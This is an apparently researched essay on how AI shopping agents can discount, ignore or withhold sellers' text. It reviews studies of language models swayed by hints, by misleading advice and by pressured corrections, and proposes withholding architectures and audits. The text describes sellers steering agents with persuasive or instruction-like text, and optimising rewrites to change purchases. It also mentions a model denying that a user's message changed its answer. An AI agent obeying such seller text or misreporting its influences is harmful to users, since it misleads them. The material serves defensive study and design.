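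Suppose a laptop maker's engineers have 1,000 hours before launch to spend on a stronger hinge or on small touches that earn good early reviews. The hinge breaks only if they neglect it, and not until the third year, long after most reviews are written. If the maker has no preference of its own, a buying agent that gives early reviews any weight will lead it to spend all 1,000 hours on the small touches. The agent would do better to ignore those reviews if the hinge matters more than the information in them.

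Most makers have some reason to build a good hinge, so an agent can give early reviews a small weight. Suppose a stronger hinge saves the maker $22 per laptop in warranty claims, while the small touches bring in $30 per laptop when reviews have full weight, and proportionally less at lower weights. The maker then works on the hinge as long as the weight is below about 0.73. A longer warranty raises that limit, so an agent can rely more on early reviews of products whose makers pay for later faults.

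A buying agent may even have reason to ignore data that the seller doesn't control. Frankel and Kartik cite a 2020 paper by Liang and Madsen, which shows that a principal may strengthen someone's incentive to work by committing to disregard predictive data from other people. For example, if an agent judged a new laptop entirely by similar models, the laptop's maker would gain little by making it better than those models. Ignoring the data on similar models strengthens the maker's incentive but makes the agent's predictions less accurate, so it makes sense only for an agent with enough users to influence what makers build.

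### How a fixed cost of gaming supports a small weight

Starting to game a score often has a cost of its own. A seller may have to find someone who sells fake reviews, and it risks a ban however few it buys. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a seller that adds $m\beta\gamma$ points gains $m\beta^2\gamma$ from the higher estimate and spends half of that on inflation. If there is also a fixed cost $F$, measured in the same units, the seller games only if

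$$\frac{m\gamma\beta^2}{2} > F, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \beta > \sqrt{\frac{2F}{m\gamma}}.$$

At lower weights, the score is completely honest. An agent that ignores it gives up good information and gets no extra protection in return.

Suppose half of sellers would add 15 points at full weight and the other half would add 75. True quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, so $k$ is 3. Suppose also that the fixed cost is worth 5 points of the agent's estimate. The more aggressive sellers then start to inflate only when the weight passes about 0.365.

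| Weight | Who inflates | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 1 |
| 0.36 | Nobody | 0.41 |
| 0.37 | The aggressive half | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | The aggressive half | 1.13 |

The best weight is just below the point where gaming begins, and gives a lower loss than the 0.56 possible without a fixed cost. But the loss jumps as soon as the agent passes that point, and at a weight of 0.5 the agent would do better to ignore the score. A developer who doesn't know the exact threshold should therefore choose a weight well below it. Marketplaces can raise the threshold by punishing fake reviews more severely. AI tools that make gaming easy to start would lower it. At a fixed cost of 1 point, the safe weight drops to about 0.16.

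### What the agent loses by ignoring sellers

An agent that discards a seller's whole description loses facts it can't get elsewhere. A magazine may have tested last year's laptop, while only the seller knows that this year's version has a different battery. Sellers also describe limitations because they want to avoid returns. "Not suitable for gaming" is more credible than "perfect for students", since a seller rarely gains by inventing a weakness.

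Ignoring sellers' own evidence may also favour those with a long record. As tailored applications became less useful on Freelancer.com, employers relied more on reputation. The correlation between reputation and replies rose by 22%, and Cui and colleagues note that this could help established workers at the expense of newcomers. A new laptop maker with no reviews could likewise struggle to make the sales it needs to get them. Independent tests of new products would help, as would an agent that occasionally buys an unproven product when a bad purchase would cost little.

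If agents ignored everything from sellers, they would discourage evidence that sellers can't fake as well as empty praise. A seller has no reason to pay for a laboratory report that won't affect the agent's choice.

Sellers can also shift their manipulation to whatever the agent still reads. In the earlier example with two equally inflatable scores, an agent that dropped one would have to rely more on the other, and sellers would inflate that one by about 40% more. Sellers who stop polishing their descriptions might buy more reviews or try to influence the websites the agent treats as independent.

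Information that an agent tries to ignore may still affect its choice. For example, if a marketplace ranks laptops by star rating and the agent considers only the first page, the ratings affect which laptop it chooses even though it never reads them.

### The argument over filtered evidence

Writers on rationality have debated the same problem less formally. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer makes only true statements but leaves out everything that doesn't help the sale. If buyers took each statement at face value, an arguer with enough facts to choose from could convince them of almost anything.

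Yudkowsky's answer is to consider both the reported fact and the rule the speaker used to choose it. Suppose a coin comes up heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing the results, the coin is 89% likely to favour heads. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%. Ignoring the report would leave the probability at 50%, which is wrong in both cases.

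A speaker's silence is also evidence. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky argues that the listener's belief should rise as the arguer keeps making points and fall sharply when the arguer stops, because no more points are coming. If a good laptop's seller would have found ten strong selling points, a listing with three weak ones should therefore lower the agent's estimate of the laptop.

Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss anything unwelcome: "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it." A buying agent could make this mistake by ignoring a verified battery test just because the seller supplied it.

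Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) defends ignoring arguments one can't judge. Alexander read a book that rewrote ancient history and found it obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. Other unorthodox authors were just as convincing, although their theories contradicted each other. Alexander concluded that reading the arguments was useless for someone without expert knowledge, and decided to accept the view of professional archaeologists.

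This is compatible with Yudkowsky's rule. Alexander notes that if false arguments sound exactly as convincing as true ones, the correct Bayesian response is to keep one's prior belief, so perfect discounting would also give the argument no weight. The difference is that Yudkowsky's listener can work out how the speaker chose the facts, while Alexander's reader has learned from experience that it can't. Demski adds in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that the Bayesian treatment of such evidence also runs into mathematical problems.

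Alexander does this only with notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields, but considers it the right strategy for most people most of the time. Alexander also admits that only people who still listen to strange arguments can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. Similarly, an agent that ignores unknown sellers will be hard to fool, but it may never find an excellent laptop from a maker nobody has heard of.

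### Matching the rule to the signal

In this table, demanding a signal means refusing products without it, or marking them down according to how many sellers could have supplied it.

| Signal | Rule | Condition that decides |
|---|---|---|
| A fact nearly every seller can prove, such as weight | Demand | The agent can check the proof cheaply |
| A laboratory report that only some sellers have | Demand by marking down silence | The share of sellers that could have a report; outright refusal makes sense only if it leads enough sellers to test |
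| A test the seller designs | Demand a stated standard | Sellers can afford to meet it, and enough buyers insist on it |
| Ratings and review counts | Discount and cap | True manipulability is less than twice the estimate, and the agent also weighs price or tests |
| An inflatable score with a close substitute that is harder to inflate | Ignore | The agent can't give the two signals separate weights; otherwise discount |
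| A promise with consequences if false, such as "16 gigabytes" | Discount | The seller will still be there to pay a refund |
| Praise that nothing after the sale could disprove | Ignore | Sellers of bad products would write it as often as sellers of good ones |
| Text that tries to give the agent instructions | Ignore | The text comes from a seller and not from the user |

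## Whether a language model can discount what it reads, and how to withhold it

Ordinary code can discount a rating by multiplying it by 0.59, but a language model reads a listing as a whole, and nobody can set the weight it gives to a single sentence. A developer can instead tell the model to distrust or disregard the seller's text, or keep the text away from the part of the buying agent that makes the choice.

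### Hints from a professor, a dog and a liar

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how far an unsupported hint moves a model's answers. They gave three small models four-option multiple-choice questions and added a sentence saying that a professor, a friend or a dog thinks a particular option is right. They ran each question 200 to 500 times with and without the hint to see how often the model picked that option.

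The hint raised the option's log-odds by a roughly constant amount. An option's odds are the chance that the model picks it divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 10% chance −2.2 and a 90% chance +2.2. The table converts the average shifts for one model, Qwen 3.5-2B, back into percentages.

| Source of the hint | Average shift in log-odds | An option picked 10% of the time rises to | An option picked 50% of the time rises to |
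|---|---|---|---|
| A professor | 3.86 | 84% | 98% |
| A dog | 2.40 | 55% | 92% |
| "A malicious actor trying to mislead you" | 0.44 | 15% | 61% |

A friend's hint worked about as well as a dog's. In one answer the model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

Guo and colleagues then told two of the models how reliable the source was. Suppose a predictor is right with probability $r$ and otherwise names one of the three wrong options at random. It names the right option with probability $r$ and any particular wrong one with probability $(1-r)/3$. A model that believes this description should change the named option's log-odds by

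$$\ln\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At 25% the predictor is only guessing, so the hint should have no effect. Below 25%, the hint should count against the option.

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Rule the option out | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

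Both models moved towards the named option even when the predictor was always wrong. When the predictor was only guessing, Qwen's chance of picking the named option rose from 49% to 85%, and Gemma's from 49% to 72%. Qwen's response to a 95% accurate predictor was about right, but it discounted too little as the stated accuracy fell.

Warning the models reduced the effect of hints but did not remove it. In another test, the hint sat in a passage presented as retrieved from a question-and-answer website, which is closer to how an agent meets a listing. The researchers added a warning that the passage was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its suggested answer. This cut the professor's effect on Qwen from 3.67 to 1.71 and the dog's from 2.01 to 0.99. Even after the warning, the dog's hint would lift an option from 50% to about 73%. Gemma's shifts fell by about 1.5 but also stayed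 well above zero. Both models did move away from an option when a professor said it was *not* the answer, so they could follow a direct statement even though they could not work out what an unreliable source implied.

These models have only two to three billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Guo and colleagues chose small models because each question needed hundreds of runs, and they leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way. The models behind the main shopping agents are almost certainly far larger, so I would not apply these figures to them.

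Qwen's answers to some questions were much easier to sway than others, whatever the source of the hint. Among questions where the hint named a wrong option, the researchers selected the fifth on which a friend's hint swayed Qwen most. On those questions, the malicious hint made the wrong answer 19 percentage points more likely, compared with 6 points for a random selection. If the same pattern holds in models of other sizes, a seller could find an agent's weak spots by testing many products and phrases, even if the average effect is small.

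### How larger models read a speaker's motives

Larger models can discount well when the scenario is short and the motive is stated. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models scenarios about finance, real estate and medicine in which a speaker recommends an option. The speaker might be a stranger or a friend, and might earn nothing or a large sum for it. Each model rated the speaker's trustworthiness, the speaker's incentive and the quality of the option. The researchers then calculated how a rational listener with the same view of the speaker would rate the option, and correlated those ratings with the model's own. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

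| Test | Correlation with a rational listener |
|---|---|
| Short scenarios, four large models | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| Short scenarios, three reasoning models | 0.33 to 0.72 |
| Short scenarios, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | 0.29 to 0.61 |
| 300 real YouTube sponsorships, three large models | −0.01 to 0.19 |
| The same sponsorships, with a reminder to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives | 0.03 to 0.31 |

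The skill almost disappeared on real advertising, even though the researchers had removed brand names so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. The models also did worse on the longest transcripts than on the shortest. A product listing is more like a sponsored video than a short scenario, since most of it describes the product and none of it mentions what the seller stands to earn. The low correlation means that the models' view of the speaker hardly affected their view of the product, but it doesn't prove that they were too trusting. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by late 2026.

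Language models seem to discount a message more easily when the sender's motive is obvious. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), AI agents doing audit work received messages that pushed them towards a particular estimate. When a message also contained an inducement, such as a hint about employment, the agents shifted their estimates less than when it contained neutral filler of the same length. They were also 41 percentage points more likely to escalate. This fits the Magentic Marketplace results, where strong models resisted boasts and scare stories. However, a competent seller will avoid making its motive so obvious.

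### Judging advice correctly and following it anyway

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on tasks where they had to act. In the shopping tasks, the agent had to find the best deal among four listings for the same kind of item and avoid a scam. The listings came from Facebook Marketplace and Kijiji, and the scams were real ones that those sites later removed. Another AI model, which knew the right answer, sent the agent a suggestion that was either helpful or designed to mislead.

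Misleading suggestions lowered the share of shopping tasks that the agents solved by 46 percentage points on average. There were only ten shopping tasks, so the exact size of this drop is uncertain, but every model did much worse. Across all three kinds of task, which also included choosing websites to visit and code changes to accept, the drop was 41 points.

The researchers then asked the models to rate the suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Misleading suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The models could tell bad advice from good when asked, but the bad advice still swayed their choices. Testing an agent by asking it whether a listing looks trustworthy may therefore falsely reassure a developer, because the agent could recognise a misleading listing and still buy the product.

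### Telling a model to ignore text

Instructions sometimes work. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave ten open-weight models the role of a travel assistant on a booking site that favoured certain airlines. Each model saw a sponsored flight and another on a similar schedule for about half the price. The researchers then added a sentence to the user's request.

| What the user adds | Sponsored flight recommended |
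|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

This was an easy case because there were only two flights, with a large difference in price. The bias also came from a single instruction by the site's operator, which the user could describe exactly. The two best requests also gave the model a different way to choose, so they may have worked without making it ignore anything. Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore a product's position on the page, which is not an instruction that a model can set aside, and this had little effect.

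A general instruction to be sceptical may make a buying agent reject true battery figures along with false ones. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with simulated users who challenged both right and wrong answers. This design measured how well a model tells good challenges from bad ones separately from how readily it gives in. Llama 3.3 70B gave up a correct answer 97% of the time when the user claimed authority. An instruction to change an answer only for reasons that survive a second look cut this to 11%, but it also cut the model's acceptance of valid corrections from 99% to 38%. The instruction made GPT-6 Luna less ready to give in, but no better at telling good challenges from bad ones.

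Size alone didn't protect the models here, since Llama, with 70 billion parameters, gave in more often than a model with 3 billion. Citing a textbook that the model could not consult made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four worse at telling right from wrong. More forceful wording added little, so a seller would probably gain more from citing a laboratory than from making a claim more forcefully.

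The same models did much better with a rule they could check. In a second study, they acted as customer-service agents that could change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never broke the rule in the 960 conversations each had without that confirmation. "Require a confirmed battery test" may therefore be a much safer instruction than "be careful with battery claims", as long as the confirmation doesn't come from the seller.

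People also struggle to disregard what they have seen. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) found that inadmissible evidence often influenced judges who knew they should set it aside. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest, and that the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose books through a chat with an AI system that promoted sponsored ones. One group received a warning and saw prominent labels throughout. When its members later learned how the system had tried to persuade them, the share who kept their book fell by only 5 percentage points, though some may have kept it because they liked it.

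### Keeping the text away from the choice

An instruction to discount a seller's text works only if the model can resist the text's influence after reading it. Withholding the text from the part of the agent that chooses avoids relying on that ability.

Robinson and colleagues compared warning a model that advice might be manipulative with a procedure that withholds the adviser's message from some of the model's queries. In the first query, the model reads the message and extracts only the recommended action. In the second, it rates that action without seeing the message, and in the third, it decides what to do as if there had been no advice. A formula then chooses between the recommended action and the independent one. Under misleading advice, the procedure recovered 36 percentage points of performance, and the warning recovered 18. In the shopping tasks, the figures were 45 and 25.

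The procedure also wasted good advice, lowering performance by 17 points when the adviser was helpful. The formula explains much of this. It starts with a trust level of 0.5 and, after rating the first suggestion at $v$, moves it to

$$0.5 + \frac{v\,|v|}{4}.$$

The agent follows the suggestion only if this exceeds the model's estimated success rate without advice. If that rate is 70%, the first suggestion needs a rating of about 0.89. Helpful suggestions averaged only 0.54, so a model that is already fairly good ignores most of the help it gets.

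For the laptop purchase, an agent could withhold sellers' prose as follows.

1. Before any browsing, the agent turns the request into fixed criteria. These might be a full price of at most $1,000, at least 16 gigabytes of memory, and then battery life at full brightness ahead of weight. It asks the user which of the last two matters more, since agents otherwise tend to favour whichever the user mentioned first.
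2. It searches with the site's filters and sorts by the user's criteria instead of accepting the default order.
3. A separate reader, with no power to buy, goes through each listing and fills in a form with the model number, every charge, memory, weight, battery hours and the test conditions. Each entry must be a number, a code or "missing", so praise has nowhere to go. Text disguised as instructions can still corrupt an entry, but it can't trigger a payment.
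4. Ordinary code adds up the full price for the configuration the user needs and removes laptops that fail a requirement.
5. The agent looks up the finalists in independent sources and ranks them in code. If a language model has to compare them, the agent hides the sellers' names and badges, shuffles the order, and repeats the comparison several times.

Suppose that the search leaves three laptops.

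| Laptop | Prose that the reader drops | What the form contains | After calculation and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Our best-selling travel companion" | $899 with 8 GB, $120 more for 16 GB, 1.2 kg, 13 hours, conditions missing | $1,019, over the limit |
| B | "A dependable work laptop" | $949, $15 delivery, 16 GB, 1.4 kg, 10 hours at full brightness | $964, and a magazine's own test confirms the 10 hours |
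| C | "All-day battery, recommended by experts" | $929, free delivery, 16 GB, 1.1 kg, 18 hours with a dim screen | $929, and a database of model numbers gives 1.3 kg |

The agent buys B. Laptop C has no battery figure at full brightness, so the agent uses 9.3 hours, the value calculated earlier for a missing result when half of sellers could supply one. An agent that read the full listings might well have favoured A for its low headline price or C for its 18 hours.

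Searching widely takes time because shops limit automated visits. The CAVEAT marketplaces imitate these limits with a robot check that appears after 80 requests in five minutes. At just under that rate, an agent could go through all 88 pages of search results in the largest catalogue in about six minutes, but opening all 2,112 product pages would take more than two hours. So it has to narrow the list using what the results pages show.

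### What still gets through

Sellers can still lie in the form, because they write most of what goes into it. C's seller gained nothing from "recommended by experts", but would have gained a 200-gram advantage if the agent hadn't looked up the weight. Withholding prose removes only claims that deserved no weight, so the agent must still demand, discount or ignore each entry according to what kind of evidence it is.

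The reader is a language model too, so persuasive text can affect what it writes down. It might enter 18 hours as the full-brightness figure, or infer a feature from the title, as the agents in *Shopping Companion* did. A developer can require the reader to copy the exact words behind each entry and use code to check that those words appear in the listing. This would catch facts that the reader invented, but not false claims that the seller wrote. Code that totals the charges can't include a charge that the reader missed, which is how the calculator in Ning's experiment went wrong. The agent should therefore compare its total with the final amount at checkout before paying.

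Inflated ratings and keywords can still bring a listing to the reader, even if the form leaves them out. Filters have the same weakness because they sort products by figures that sellers supplied.

Some useful facts, such as limitations a seller admits, won't fit in the form. A checklist of common limitations would help, but it would miss any that its designer hadn't thought of.

### CAVEAT-Harness

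Nobody seems to have tested this whole design, but Li and colleagues tested two related steps in the CAVEAT marketplaces. Their CAVEAT-Harness makes the model write down the user's requirements, preferences and stated priorities before it starts browsing, and these stay fixed throughout. It also gives the model a tool to use before buying, which makes it explain, based on what it has seen, why it has searched enough, and check whether a missing or conflicting fact could change its choice.

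The table shows how often agents bought the best product under steering. The middle column covers agents that received much the same guidance in their instructions, without the written specification or the tool.

| Model and test | No help | Guidance as instructions | CAVEAT-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, general-retail marketplace | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, 2,112 products | 0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |
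| Qwen3.5-27B, 16 of the retail tasks | 0% | – | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B after further training, same 16 tasks | – | – | 22.9% |

With the instructions, the agents took 2.2 times the original running time, compared with 2.6 times with the harness, so extra effort explains little of the gap. Sol's 80% success rate is close to the 90% it reached in the large catalogue without steering. The 80% comes from a test with only 15 runs per condition, but the difference between 12 successes and none is too large to be chance.

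Most of the improvement in the large catalogue came from the checking tool. Used alone, it raised Sol's rate to 66.7%, while the written specification alone raised it to only 6.7%. Having the tool available sometimes led the model to search further, even before using it. The specification probably helped less because a clear list of requirements doesn't help an agent that stops on the first page and never sees the best laptop.

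Smaller models gained much less. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced in a separate simulated environment, and then on Sol's corrections at points that Qwen itself had reached in laptop tasks. In 16 test tasks involving other products, the trained Qwen still bought the best product less than a quarter of the time. For now, users who want an agent that runs on their own computer may have to accept much weaker protection.

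The harness doesn't hide sellers' text, so its success is evidence for structured searching and checking rather than for withholding text. Every fact in the CAVEAT listings was also true, and an agent that carefully justifies its choice from marketplace evidence would rely on a false battery figure just as it would on a true one.

### An audit that changes only the seller's text

If an agent really ignores a seller's prose, rewriting that prose can't change what it buys. A developer can test this with saved copies of shopping pages.

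1. Run the agent twice on identical pages for several hundred purchases, and count how often it buys a different product the second time.
2. Rewrite the prose of one listing on each page without changing any fact, run the agent again, and count the changes.
3. Compare the two rates.

The runs on identical pages are necessary because language models' answers vary from run to run. Basta and colleagues found that a neutral request to double-check made models abandon up to 21% of their correct answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) likewise argues that detecting commercial influence requires a neutral baseline that holds up despite this randomness and changes in a request's wording.

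Suppose an agent changes its choice in 12% of 400 purchases when nothing has changed, and in 18% when one listing has new prose. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so the prose probably has some influence. If both rates were 12%, the developer could rule out only an effect larger than about 4.5 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many purchases.

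The developer should also count how often the agent switches to the rewritten product, since that is what a seller would pay for. The test needs many close decisions, because those are where a rewrite changes purchases most. Suppose a rewrite adds 0.44 to a product's log-odds, which is the size of the malicious hint's effect on Qwen. A product that the agent buys half the time would then gain 11 percentage points, while one that it buys 90% of the time would gain only 3.

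Testing a single bland rewrite may miss the problem, since only some of the rewrites that Allouah and colleagues tested had large effects. The developer should therefore have another AI model write many versions, keep the most effective one, and measure its effect again in fresh runs. The first measurement would probably be too high, because the version that scores best is likely to have benefited from chance (the optimiser's curse).

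An agent that always buys the cheapest laptop would pass this audit but be useless, so the developer should also change facts that ought to matter, such as the result of a magazine's battery test, and confirm that the agent responds. The developer can then list a false weight for a laptop to see whether the agent catches it. If the agent uses a form, comparing the entries before and after each change shows whether the seller's influence entered through the reader or a later step.

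Asking the agent whether the text influenced it is no substitute. When models tested by Basta and colleagues abandoned a correct answer in response to a user who offered no evidence, most usually admitted that the user's message had prompted the change, but one denied it 31% of the time.

Saved pages also keep the search results in a fixed order. In a live shop, a listing with new prose might match more search terms and move up the page. A developer can measure this effect only with access to the marketplace's ranking system, or by changing real listings and watching where they appear.
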